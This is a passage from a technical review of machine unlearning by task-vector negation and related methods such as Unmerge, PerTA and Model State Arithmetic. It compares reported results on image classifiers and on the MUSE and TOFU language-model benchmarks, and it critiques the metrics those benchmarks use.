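For most of the models, this amounts to editing the last layer. The method needs unlabelled images and class names from the task, but no weights from the source model. At λ = 1, the target change in similarities is equal and opposite to the change that fine-tuning caused. In ordinary negation, λ instead measures distance along the fine-tuning path through all the weights, so a good value for one method is little help in choosing a value for the other.

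Park and Cho averaged over 240 combinations of source model, target model and task. The starting accuracy was 61.0% on the task to be removed, 75.8% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 72.3% on ImageNet.

| λ | Loss on removed task | Loss on CIFAR-100 | Loss on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.0 points | 1.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 1.0 | 35.2 points | 4.5 points | 6.7 points |

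The first half of the edit removed 23 points of target accuracy for each point lost on CIFAR-100, compared with only about 3.5 in the second half. In a finer sweep over 160 of the combinations, the target and control curves ran parallel beyond λ = 1, so further subtraction simply degraded the model. Continuing to near-complete erasure removed the last 8 points of target accuracy but lowered control accuracy by 25 points.

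The early part of this pattern also appears in weight-space negation. When Ilharco and colleagues varied λ, target accuracy at first fell faster than ImageNet accuracy, which did not happen with random vectors. A developer who drives target accuracy to zero may therefore do most of the damage to the model's other abilities while removing the last small part of the target ability.

Park and Cho also tested ordinary weight-space negation in 32 cases where the source and target were the same model. At λ = 1, it lowered accuracy on the removed task from 58.3% to 28.2%. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, but CIFAR-100 accuracy fell by 13.4. With ImageNet as the only control, the edited model would have kept 98% of its original score and passed the 95% rule. The test used a fixed λ and fine-tuned copies with very small adapters, so its numbers are not directly comparable with the original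 CLIP results. Still, it gives a strong reason not to rely on a single control task, as the original experiment did.

### Using the retain set to decide what to subtract

The two-weight example showed that the forget set alone doesn't reveal which parts of an update the model also needs for the retained data. *Unmerge*, a method from September 2026, addresses this weakness. It starts from the total weight change from training the full model, τ_m = θ_full − θ₀, and tries to separate out a forget component τ_F at each layer.

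The method builds on the finding that a layer's task vector lies approximately in the span of that layer's inputs. It passes the forget images and the retain images through the network and records the inputs to each layer. From these it finds a small number of directions that characterise the forget images, and similarly for the retain images. Let P_F and P_R be the matrices that keep only the part of a vector lying along each set of directions. The method then looks for the τ_F that minimises

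‖(τ_m − τ_F)P_F‖² + β‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖²

and sets the layer's new weights to W_full − λτ_F. (The paper uses λ for the penalty called β here, and α for the scaling coefficient.)

The first term is small when the update left in the model has little effect along the forget directions. The second is small when the piece to be subtracted has little effect along the retain directions, and the third keeps that piece short. The exact solution multiplies each part of the update by

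1 / (1 + γ + βσ²)

where σ is the cosine of the angle between a forget direction and its closest counterpart among the retain directions. With β = 5 and γ = 0.5, which the study used for pre-trained networks, a direction that belongs only to the forget images gets a factor of 0.67. A direction that both sets share completely gets 0.15. The edit therefore concentrates on whatever is peculiar to the forget images, and λ scales the result. In practice the method takes 100 optimisation steps toward this solution and stops there.

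The forget component can only use directions found in the forget data. In the two-weight model, the only such direction is (1, 1), so the method could shorten the vector but could not turn it into the correct edit, (0, 1). The method needs forget data with some directions that other data doesn't share.

The main experiments tested removing whole groups of classes from ResNet-50, a standard image network. The groups were trees, aquatic mammals and vehicles on CIFAR-100, with five classes each, and groups of ten classes on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The networks had trained on these images, so they could be compared with networks retrained without them. The table shows results for networks that started from pre-trained weights, using the best of three Unmerge variants for each dataset.

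| Dataset and model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100, mean of three groups** | | | |
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| Plain negation | 2.3% | 95.1% | 72.8% |
| NegMerge | 3.4% | 95.8% | 73.5% |
| Unmerge | 0.1% | 99.8% | 79.3% |
| **Tiny ImageNet, dogs and cats** | | | |
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 100.0% | 74.5% |
| Plain negation | 0.3% | 89.7% | 62.6% |
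| NegMerge | 0.9% | 91.6% | 64.3% |
| Unmerge | 0.0% | 99.9% | 73.6% |

Plain negation made the models forget nearly all the targeted data, but lowered test accuracy by about 8 points on one dataset and 12 on the other. With networks trained from scratch, it could leave forgetting incomplete and still reduce accuracy on the retained data. After an attempt to make one such network forget the insects and similar animals in Tiny ImageNet, it still classified 23.2% of the forget images correctly, while its accuracy on the retained images had fallen to 96.3%.

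Some of Unmerge's advantage comes from how the comparison was set up. Unlike plain negation, it had access to the retain images. NegMerge merged only three vectors, fewer than the five that had proved too few on Cars. The study also computed the negation vectors from the full model, the version that the mathematics suggests will give the weaker signal. The vectors still had a usable direction, even though the full model already classified almost every forget image correctly.

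An ablation gives better evidence for the method itself. The study scores each edit by how closely the edited model's forget, retain and test accuracies all match the retrained model's, with 1 for a perfect match. On trees, with the forget and retain directions both chosen by how much the images vary along them, the first term alone scored 0.48. Adding the retain penalty, which uses information about the retain set, raised the score to 0.98, and the third term made almost no further difference.

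Leaving the first 35 to 40 of the network's 53 convolutional layers unedited improved retain and test accuracy by 2 to 5 points without reducing forgetting. In early layers, which respond to edges and textures, the forget directions overlapped the retain directions almost completely. By the last block, the overlap had fallen to about half.

The settings for every method in the comparison were chosen by closeness to the retrained model, which a developer with a real unlearning request wouldn't have. When the request covers a whole class, the developer can reasonably use forget accuracy instead, because its target is known to be zero. The smallest λ that brought forget accuracy to 1% or below was the best available setting in five of six Unmerge configurations on trees. This rule was less reliable on Tiny ImageNet networks trained from scratch, where one variant never reached 1%.

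### How close the edited network is to a retrained one

*Unmerge* compares edited and retrained models on several measures besides accuracy. For membership inference, it runs nine attacks and averages the gap between their success on the two models. On Tiny ImageNet with pre-trained weights, the gap was 0.26 for both plain negation and NegMerge, and between 0.01 and 0.02 for Unmerge. On CIFAR-100 trees with pre-trained weights, all three methods had gaps of about 0.07 to 0.08. Damage to retain accuracy also widens the gap, so part of negation's large gap on Tiny ImageNet comes from damage that the accuracy results already show.

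Measuring how far a model's weights are from one retrained copy cannot confirm a deletion, because the variation between retraining runs is nearly as large as the effect the study was looking for. Two networks retrained from the same pre-trained weights, with the data in a different order, had updates that differed by 72–73% of their length. The unedited full model and every Unmerge edit differed from the retrained reference by 75%.

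Output probabilities are more informative than accuracy. On the forget images, one Unmerge variant gave probabilities closer to the retrained model's than did gradient ascent or relabelling, which trains the network to attach wrong labels to those images. Another variant matched the retrained model's forget accuracy to within 0.12 percentage points, but its probabilities diverged from the retrained model's more than those of any other method tested.

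The study also looks at features, the numbers a network computes just before its final classification. A network that has never seen trees places pictures of them among its other classes, while one trained on trees tends to keep them apart. The study measures the distance between forget and retain features and reports the gap between this distance and the retrained model's, as a fraction of the retrained model's distance. For trees and pre-trained weights, the gap was 0.22 before any edit. Plain negation and NegMerge raised it to 0.67, and Unmerge raised it slightly, to between 0.25 and 0.32. Subtraction therefore made the features less like those of a retrained network, even as the accuracies became more similar. For networks trained from scratch, the gap started at 0.67, and two of the Unmerge variants reduced it to about 0.1.

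Two further checks weaken the class-level scores as evidence of forgetting. The first left the full model's weights unchanged and blocked the forgotten classes from its output. The masked model matched the retrained model on both accuracy and membership inference, although nothing had been removed from its weights. In the second, a linear classifier trained on the frozen features could still identify the forgotten classes after every approximate unlearning method in the study, including Unmerge.

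The second result needs careful interpretation, because a network trained only on other objects may also compute features that distinguish oaks from maples. Only the excess over a network retrained without the forget set would count as a residue of that set. The first result is hard to dismiss, because if an output filter can get the same scores as a weight edit, we can't conclude from those scores that the edit removed anything from the weights. Relearning tests on image classifiers check this more directly.

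### A first trial on a language model

*Unmerge* includes a small study with Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta language model with about 3 billion parameters. The study uses TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. The forget set has 400 question–answer pairs covering 20 of these authors, and the retain set has 3,600 pairs covering the others.

The full model gave the correct forget answers an average probability of 0.95, and the retrained reference gave them 0.12. Unmerge lowered this to 0.20, a slight under-forgetting. RMU, an established method that disrupts a model's internal activations on forget-set text, lowered it to 0.04, well below the reference. The benchmark's statistical test did not distinguish either edited model from the reference at the 5% level, and their general usefulness scores were almost identical. The study counts Unmerge's slightly higher test result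 as an advantage, but it tuned Unmerge with the help of the retrained model and ran RMU at default settings. It used one model, one forget set and one random seed, and did not include plain negation.

The method needed adjustments to reach this score. With the same kind of forget directions that had worked for images, the overlap between forget and retain directions was about 0.9, and the model lost both sets of answers together. The edit became selective only after the method removed the parts of the update that lay along the 1,024 strongest retain directions. So little of the original update remained that the scaling coefficient had to be 64, compared with at most 2.5 for image networks. According to the study, such an edit extrapolates along directions specific to the forget set and no longer really subtracts what fine-tuning added. The theory had predicted this kind of difficulty for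 texts that share grammar and vocabulary.

### Requests about individual images

The CLIP and class-removal experiments show that subtraction can selectively remove an ability, but neither tests the deletion of particular data. When the forget set contains every training image of a class, the concept-level and data-level aims are the same, because a model retrained without any pictures of trees can't name them. The two aims differ if some tree pictures remain in the retain set.

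*Unmerge* demonstrates this with a request to forget half of the training images in each tree class. The retrained reference, which started from pre-trained weights, correctly classified 100% of the retained half and 74% of the forgotten half. As expected, the second figure was about the same as its accuracy on new tree pictures. One Unmerge variant scored 67% on both halves, and its accuracy on new tree pictures fell to 48%. It had partly removed the concept of a tree, although the request was only to remove some photographs. Its overall score was still above 0.9 because the retained half made up less than 3% of the retain set, so the damage had little effect on the average.

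A random sample from all 100 classes was harder still to unlearn. The retrained model classified 85% of these images correctly without having been trained on them. In a sweep of 60 configurations, Unmerge's forget and retain accuracy moved together at every value of λ, and matching the retrained model's forget accuracy lowered retain accuracy by 13 points. The random images shared no direction that distinguished them from everything else. Unmerge can detect this before any edit by computing a score that combines how much of the variation in the forget images its directions capture and how little those directions overlap with the retain set. The score was 0.17 for the tree classes and 0.07 for the random sample.

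Relabelling methods came closer to the retrained model's accuracies on the random sample, but membership attacks on the forget set were right 84–88% of the time after relabelling, compared with 63–68% for the retrained models. Relabelling would therefore have made someone who asked for erasure easier to identify.

Kim and colleagues tested plain negation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 network and chose a random 10% of the training images as the forget set. *Unmerge* also has tests on random samples, but they do not include plain negation.

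| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 94.8% | 100.0% | 94.3% |
| Plain negation | 94.9% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| NegMerge | 96.6% | 99.2% | 92.7% |

Plain negation affected the images chosen for forgetting more than the others, since forget accuracy ended 3.5 points below retain accuracy in a network that had trained on both. A vector computed by fine-tuning on specific images can apparently contain information specific to them, which a method based on shared directions would not capture.

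NegMerge was closer to the reference, with an average gap of 1.07 points across the three accuracies and a membership inference score, compared with 1.62 for plain negation. Its membership score was almost identical to the reference's, but its forget accuracy was nearly 2 points too high. Plain negation matched the reference's forget accuracy to within 0.1 points, but it did so by making the network worse at the whole task, so its accuracy on new images was 2.8 points below the reference's. The same thing happened in the two-weight model at λ = 0.5.

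## Language model benchmarks with a retrained reference model

Two language model benchmarks, MUSE and TOFU, supply a retrained reference model. MUSE tests unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. TOFU tests it on invented authors, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models. Plain negation has done badly on both. In the MUSE experiments, the edited model retained nearly all the material it was meant to forget. In TOFU experiments from January 2026, it lost much of the knowledge that unlearning should have left intact.

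### How MUSE measures unlearning

The reference model is valid only if its base model has never seen the forget set. Lee and colleagues therefore paired LLaMA-2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, with BBC articles published after its release. They used ICLM-7B for the Harry Potter novels because its pre-training data leaves out those books. They fine-tuned a full model and a reference model from each base model, for five epochs (passes through the data) each. The forget sets are large, with about 0.8 million tokens (words or word fragments) of news and 1.1 million tokens of novels.

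For the verbatim score, Lee and colleagues give the model the opening of a forget passage and use ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the real one. For the knowledge score, they had GPT-4 write questions about short excerpts, each with a brief answer that appears word for word in the excerpt. They then compare the model's answer with that phrase. They measure utility with the same kind of questions about the retain set. All three scores run from 0 to 100.

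The privacy score takes more explaining. A membership test called Min-K% Prob looks at the least probable tokens in a passage, because a model seldom gives a very low probability to any token in text it has trained on. Lee and colleagues run the test on forget passages and on similar passages held out of training, and express how well it separates them as an AUC, the probability that a random passage from one group outranks a random passage from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means that the test cannot tell the groups apart. At 0 or 1 it always can. The leakage is then

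leakage = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

On News, the retrained reference model has an AUC of 0.47. The full model's AUC is close to 0 because its forget passages look clearly memorised, which gives a leakage of −99.8%. An edit that makes those passages abnormally improbable pushes the AUC toward 1 and the leakage toward +113%. The target is a leakage within 5 percentage points of zero.

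### Negation on MUSE

Lee and colleagues computed the task vector by training the full model on the forget set for ten more epochs. The table lists negation alongside gradient ascent.

| Model | Verbatim | Forget questions | Privacy leakage | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **News** | | | | |
| Full model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
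| Negation | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| **Books** | | | | |
| Full model | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Negation | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5 | 64.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |

Negation had almost no effect. On News, the changes in all three text scores are within sampling error. On Books, the edited model still reproduces the novels almost perfectly. The only sign of forgetting is a 7-point drop in its score on questions about the novels. This drop is less than a quarter of the gap to the reference model's score, and the 95% confidence intervals before and after the edit overlap.

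Yet the introduction to the same paper describes task vectors as "especially effective" at removing both kinds of memorisation, but with a sharp drop in utility. The results support neither claim. Utility rose by 0.6 points on News and fell by 2.2 on Books. The 13.1% utility loss listed for Books is relative to the retrained model, and the full model was already about 10% below that model before any edit. The description does fit the other method in the same sentence, negative preference optimization (NPO), a variant of gradient ascent with a bounded loss. Without training on the retain set, NPO scored zero on the verbatim and question tests for both corpora. The introduction also says that task vectors struggle with larger forget sets and successive requests, but the plots of those tests cover only gradient ascent, NPO and their variants.

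The wording remains in the preprint's latest revision, which Lee and colleagues posted on 14 July 2024. The benchmark has since become a standard reference, and they presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025, so others can easily repeat the sentence. The numbers show severe under-forgetting with little collateral damage.

The paper is also inconsistent about the coefficient. Its formula for negation has none, which makes λ = 1. But according to an appendix, Lee and colleagues selected a coefficient for each subtraction method, and the value listed for task vectors is 2⁹, or 512, on both corpora. A rough calculation suggests that 512 cannot be right for an ordinary vector. Ten epochs on the News forget set come to about 120 training steps. With their optimiser and learning rate, each step moves a weight by roughly 0.00001 at most, so no weight should have moved much more than 0.0012. Multiplied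 by 512, that is about 0.6, far larger than a typical weight in such a model. Even a tenth of that change would probably ruin the network, but the scores show that it was intact. Either λ was 1, or the vector was already close to zero, which is possible because a model that already fits its forget set produces a short vector.

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* reran the baseline with MUSE's own implementation, so the vector again came from the full model and any uncertainty about λ carried over. It concludes that the method "fails completely". After the edit, verbatim overlap fell from 99.7 to 98.9 on Books but rose from 56.3 to 66.7 on News. Privacy leakage on Books moved further from zero, from −57.1 to −77.0. The rise on News and the change in privacy leakage are what one would expect from adding the forget vector instead of subtracting it. Scores on the forget questions fell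 slightly on both corpora, so the pattern isn't consistent. Still, a mistake in the sign or scale of the shared implementation would be worth ruling out before treating the two sets of results as independent evidence against the method.

Negation also took longer to train than gradient ascent. Each training step took 4.14 seconds with either method, but the reinforced copy trained for ten epochs, while gradient ascent stopped after one.

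### Subtracting predictions instead of weights

The over-trained copy can also serve for a subtraction that leaves the weights out of it. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, wanted to estimate what a model that had never read the novels would predict as each next word. They began with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities:

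v_generic = v_full − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_full)

Extra training on the novels raises the scores of tokens specific to them, so the formula lowers those scores and leaves other scores unchanged. Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tuned the full model to make the resulting generic predictions directly.

Without the max, this is negation applied to the outputs instead of the weights. If a network's logits were linear in its weights, v_reinforced − v_full would be exactly the effect of adding τ, and subtracting that effect from the logits would give the same predictions as subtracting τ from the weights. A real network's logits are not linear in its weights, so the two methods give different predictions.

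Eldan and Russinovich found that the formula wasn't enough by itself. Where the full model already gave a name from the novels a probability near 1, more training hardly changed the scores and left almost nothing to subtract. The formula could also make a name from the novels more likely. If the full model ranks "Ron" just above "Hermione" as the next word and the reinforced copy reverses the order, the subtraction lowers the probability of "Hermione" and raises that of "Ron". Eldan and Russinovich therefore had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions from the books with generic replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and used the model's predictions on the rewritten text as a second source of training labels.

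The version in MUSE drops both the dictionary and the final fine-tuning. Whenever the model generates a token, it samples from

p_full − α(p_reinforced − p_full)

This reduced verbatim overlap to 19.7 on News, close to the reference's 20.8, and to 18.0 on Books, where the reference scores 14.3. The reinforced copy therefore differed from the full model in ways specific to the forget text, but the weight subtraction did not make use of those differences. Lee and colleagues set α to 4 on News and 256 on Books, which suggests that the differences on Books were tiny and had to be amplified heavily.

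On News, the method lowered the retain score from 55.2 to 28.3, and leakage reached +109.6, near the over-forgetting extreme. The results table labels this value under-unlearning, but a positive sign means over-unlearning. On Books, the model stopped reciting the text but still scored 55.7 on questions about it, almost double the reference's 28.9. This version of the method also suppresses the knowledge rather than removing it, because the full model's weights stay unchanged and anyone who holds them can leave out the subtraction.

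### How TOFU measures unlearning

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses invented facts so that models have no prior knowledge of them. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs for each of 200 fictitious authors, based on preset attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. The three forget sets cover 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). The original study tested four methods but not task vectors, so the task vector results come from later papers.

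Word overlap is a poor measure on such data because an answer repeats much of its question. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on ROUGE before it had seen a single one of the authors, and 0.98 after training. Maini and colleagues therefore defined the truth ratio:

R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a paraphrased correct answer)

R uses length-adjusted probabilities, and it uses a paraphrase of the correct answer because training inflates the probability of the original wording. If the model gives the paraphrase 0.4 and the wrong answers 0.1 on average, R is 0.25, and the model's output evidently favors the correct answer. A model with no information about the author should have a ratio much closer to 1.

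Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the reference model's over all the forget questions. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A low p-value means that the models clearly differ, whether the edit removed too little or too much. A p-value above 0.05, the usual threshold, means that the test found no clear difference.

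Model utility combines nine scores: answer probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, on real authors and on facts about the world. Maini and colleagues use the harmonic mean so that one very low score sharply lowers the result. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of only 0.30.

Recent papers also measure extraction strength. The tester gives the model the question and the first k tokens of the answer, and finds the smallest k for which the model completes the rest exactly. For an answer of n tokens, the score is 1 − k/n, so a model that needs 5 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75. The retrained reference model still scores slightly above zero because the last word or two of many sentences are easy to guess.

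### Negation with a vector from the base model

Cai and colleagues tested negation on TOFU using Llama-3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They used a vector from the original pre-trained model with λ = 1, and trained the copy on the forget set for 20 epochs so that it would converge. They ran everything in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared evaluation framework that Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built because inconsistent metrics were making results hard to compare.

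The table gives averages over the three forget sets for the 1B model. Forget quality is given as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is perfect and the 0.05 threshold is at −1.3.

| Model | Forget extraction | Retain extraction | Model utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.599 | −11.8 |
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.244 | 0.199 | −81.1 |
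| NPO with retain training | 0.122 | 0.316 | 0.493 | −3.5 |
| Negation, λ = 1 | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.495 | −6.2 |
| Negation, λ = 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.439 | 0.565 | −1.8 |
| PerTA-grad | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.556 | −0.7 |
| PerTA-fisher | 0.080 | 0.414 | 0.562 | −0.9 |

Plain negation scored 0.059 on the forget set, close to the target of 0.064, but its retain extraction fell to 0.207, little more than a quarter of the reference model's. The two-weight model had the same fault at λ = 0.5.

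Even the match on the forget set is partly a result of averaging across forget-set sizes. With 1% of the authors to forget, extraction was 0.081, slightly above the reference's 0.069. With 5% and 10%, it was 0.049 and 0.046, below the references' 0.063 and 0.059. Damage to the retained authors grew with the size of the forget set, as retain extraction fell from 0.358 to 0.148 and then 0.114. A likely reason is that larger forget sets produced longer task vectors while λ stayed at 1, since 20 epochs on ten times as many questions takes about ten times as many training steps.

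Gradient ascent degrades faster than negation as the forget set grows, although negation's damage starts earlier. With a 1% forget set, gradient ascent kept retain extraction at 0.656 but under-forgot, leaving forget extraction at 0.189. With a 10% forget set, its model utility was zero, compared with 0.451 for negation.

### A separate coefficient for every weight

Cai and colleagues looked at the 30 weights that negation pushed hardest in the positive direction and found that most of these changes also increased the loss on the retain set. Their remedy, per-parameter task arithmetic (PerTA), shrinks each entry of the vector according to how much the weight matters to the retained data:

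θ_new = θ_full − W ⊙ (θ_forget − θ₀)

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of the vector gets its own multiplier from W. To compute W, they take one gradient of the loss on the forget set, g_f, and one on the retain set, g_r, both at the original model θ₀. For each weight,

W_grad = |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)

W_fisher = g_f² / (g_f² + g_r²)

A small constant in each formula prevents division by zero. W_fisher is named after the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. The squared gradient approximates this measure. If a weight's forget gradient is three times its retain gradient, W_grad is 0.75 and W_fisher is 0.9. If the ratio is reversed, they are 0.25 and 0.1, so squaring separates the weights more sharply.

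In the two-weight model, PerTA corrects only part of the error that plain subtraction makes. At the starting point, the forget example's gradient on w₁ is twice the size of the retain example's, and the retain gradient on w₂ is zero. W_grad is therefore (2/3, 1), and the edit takes the full model from (1, 1) to (1/3, 0). Plain subtraction would have ended at (0, 0), and the reference is (1, 0). PerTA correctly removes all of w₂ and keeps a third of w₁, a combination no single λ can produce, but it still removes two thirds of a weight that should not have changed. The gradients show that both datasets use w₁, but not that the retain set alone would have produced its value.

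The TOFU results are similar. On the 1B model, W_fisher doubled retain extraction from 0.207 to 0.414, closing about 38% of the gap to the reference. On the 3B model, it also doubled retain extraction, from 0.304 to 0.613, against a reference of 0.887. Forget extraction rose only a little, and forget quality improved greatly. When the forget set was 5% of the authors, the p-value on the 1B model rose from about 0.000002 to 0.46. At 10%, W_grad reached 0.08 and passed the test, but W_fisher reached only 0.02 and failed.

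The individual weighting accounts for much less of this gain than the comparison with plain negation implies. Cai and colleagues also report results for halving the vector (the λ = 0.5 row in the table), which recovers slightly more retain extraction than either version of PerTA. PerTA leaves less extraction on the forget set, 0.072 or 0.080 instead of 0.096, and has better forget quality at every forget set size. At 10% the advantage is slim, with W_fisher at 0.077 on the forget set and 0.295 on the retain set, compared with 0.082 and 0.309 for halving. The plain negation baseline was weak largely because it fixed λ at 1. The 95% rule that Ilharco and colleagues used would have excluded this value if model utility had been the control score, since the edited model kept only 83% of its original utility.

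Another of their comparisons supports the same conclusion. They removed the smaller half of the vector's entries and left the rest at full strength. At 1%, every average they report was identical to plain negation's, so the small entries apparently contribute very little to either the forgetting or the damage.

PerTA also performs unevenly on other models. With Llama 8B and 5% of the authors to forget, retain extraction was good, at 0.882 against the reference's 0.992, but forget extraction was 0.164, more than twice the reference's 0.074. The p-value was about 0.00003. With Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model, forget extraction was closer to the reference, at 0.107 against 0.082, but the retain score was less than half the reference's. The balance between incomplete forgetting and loss of retained knowledge varies with the model, and PerTA has no setting that corrects for it.

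The extra computing time is modest. For the 10% set on the 1B model, training the copy took 4.8 minutes, computing W took 2.0 minutes, and the subtraction took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 23 minutes for NPO with retain training. But PerTA needs retain data, so it loses one of negation's original advantages. A fifth of that data was enough for nearly the same results.

### Opposite failures on the same news articles

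Cai and colleagues also ran the News task from MUSE, again with LLaMA-2 7B. Their full and retrained models scored within about a point of those in MUSE, so the two sets of results can be compared.

| Model | Verbatim | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference (Lee and colleagues) | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Negation, vector from the full model (Lee and colleagues) | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
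| Negation, vector from the full model (*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*) | 66.7 | 62.5 | 50.3 |
| Negation, vector from the base model (Cai and colleagues) | 10.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| PerTA-fisher (Cai and colleagues) | 19.1 | 38.5 | 46.4 |

Two studies use the same name for their baseline, but one found that it had no effect and the other found that it destroyed the model. After plain negation, the model answered a question about the half-life of a plutonium isotope, a fact from the retain set, with a string of digits and broken phrases. PerTA restored the correct answer. When asked to name a tour guide from a forgotten article, the PerTA model invented an Italian name, which counts as success under the data-level aim. Its verbatim score nearly matched that of the retrained reference model, but its retain score was about 10 points lower.

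The starting point of the vector may not explain the whole contrast, because the learning rate also differed. Lee and colleagues trained the copy at 0.00001 and Cai and colleagues at 0.0001, both for ten epochs. A rate ten times higher can move the weights up to ten times as far, and with λ fixed at 1, the longer vector is not scaled down. The learning rate then acts as an unintended scaling coefficient. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Task Simplex Arithmetic*, likewise found task vectors highly sensitive to the fine-tuning configuration in models that combine images and text. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that deliberately varies the starting checkpoint, as Rezaei and colleagues did.

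None of these baselines shows the best result negation could achieve. The results for λ = 0.5 on TOFU suggest that a search over λ would reduce over-forgetting considerably, though halving the vector still left retain extraction 0.31 below the reference on average. Nobody has reported results on News for intermediate values of λ, which might produce a useful edit.

### Where the scores mislead

A membership score should be read alongside a utility score, because a model that is no longer useful can still score well on a privacy test. Gradient ascent on News had a leakage of 5.2, just outside the accepted range and by far the best of the eight methods, but it scored zero on every other measure. It is presumably the one algorithm that the MUSE abstract describes as avoiding severe leakage.

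TOFU's utility score has the reverse problem, since it can stay high when a model is damaged. Six of its nine components test real authors and general facts, which plain negation left mostly intact. Only three test the retained authors, where the damage occurred. On the 3B model, both versions of PerTA had slightly higher utility than the retrained reference (0.66 against 0.657), although their retain extraction was 27 to 32 points lower on a 100-point scale. The score is a harmonic mean, so a component near zero lowers it sharply, but one that is only poor has much less effect.

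Forget quality depends heavily on the number of questions. The 1% forget set has only 40, so even the unedited full model gets a p-value of about 0.007. With the 400 questions of the 10% set, the same model's p-value is around 10⁻²¹. Plain negation passed at 1%, with p = 0.40, and failed by eleven orders of magnitude at 10%. Its edits did get worse as the forget set grew, but the test also became much better at detecting a difference. The table of TOFU results averages the logarithms of the p-values over the three forget sets, so the largest set largely determines the average. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference in truth ratios, and doesn't show that the unlearned and retrained models are alike.

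Scores based on exact wording can err in either direction. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, an invented author's genre is French literature. Their unlearned model answered "magical realism", as the retrained model did, but still got a ROUGE score of 0.87 because the rest of the sentence matched the true answer. They propose asking GPT-4o whether an answer is closest in meaning to the true answer, the retrained model's answer or a wrong one. On the retain set, extraction strength can err the other way, because an edited model that states the right fact in new words can lose most of its score. Such rewording may account for some of the retain damage in the TOFU table, but it can't account for all of it, because plain negation also fell far below the reference on ROUGE, which tolerates small changes of phrasing.

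Both benchmarks are also easier than a real unlearning request, because the developer receives exact lists of what to forget and what to keep. Maini and colleagues point out that finding either list would be a hard problem, and that TOFU only covers forgetting everything about a person rather than a single fact about them. The model also learned the material recently, during fine-tuning. Facts absorbed from many documents during pre-training may be stored quite differently in the weights.

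## Experiments that change the checkpoint the vector is computed from

Rezaei and colleagues deliberately varied the starting checkpoint, whose effect could not be isolated in the News results. Their method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), negates a vector computed from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set. They posted the first version of the study in June 2025 and revised it for the ICLR conference in 2026, adding experiments that changed one of the main results.

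### The formula and the retain vector

MSA fine-tunes one copy of the earlier checkpoint θ₀ on the forget set. If retain data is available, it fine-tunes a second copy of the same checkpoint on a sample of that data. The new weights are

θ_new = θ_full − λ(θ_forget − θ₀) + β(θ_retain − θ₀)

The last bracket is the retain vector, and β sets how much of it to add back. On TOFU, the retain sample is the same size as the forget set, so the compute needed doesn't grow with the rest of the training data. When the request covers 10% of the authors, the sample has 400 of the 3,600 retained questions.

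Adding the retain vector solves the two-weight example. The forget vector there is (1, 1) and the retain vector is (1, 0), so with λ = β = 1 the full model moves from (1, 1) to (1, 0), which is the retrained reference model. No value of λ achieves this by subtraction alone. But the example overstates how well the method works, because its retain set has only one member and the "sample" is the whole set. A retain vector computed from a complete retain set is just the retrained model minus θ₀, and anyone who had it could add it to θ₀ and skip the subtraction. A vector computed from a sample can protect only what the sample has in common with the rest of the retain set.

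### Forgetting a tenth of the TOFU authors

The first version compared starting points for the vector on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A vector computed from the full model clearly failed, with a utility of 0.26 and a forget quality of 9.9 × 10⁻⁷. With a vector from the instruction-tuned model, which had been trained to follow requests but not yet trained on the invented authors, both scores were 0.47. The retrained reference scored 0.54 and 1.00. Removing the retain vector lowered forget quality to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, so the earlier checkpoint alone was not enough to pass the test.

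Rezaei and colleagues also used their GPT-4o comparison to compute a recovery score, the share of forget questions on which GPT-4o picked the retrained model's answer from the candidates. The score was 0.41 for the earlier checkpoint, compared with 0.99 for the retrained model.

That gap probably exaggerates the shortfall. The retrained model generates made-up facts about authors who were not in its training data, and it scores 0.99 because its own made-up facts are among the candidates. A second model retrained with a different random seed would generate some different facts and score lower, and its score would be a fairer target.

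The first version repeated the experiment on a model trained on the authors for seven epochs. "Forgotten" is the share of forget questions on which GPT-4o did not pick the true answer. "Retained" is the share of retain questions on which it picked either the true answer or the retrained model's answer.

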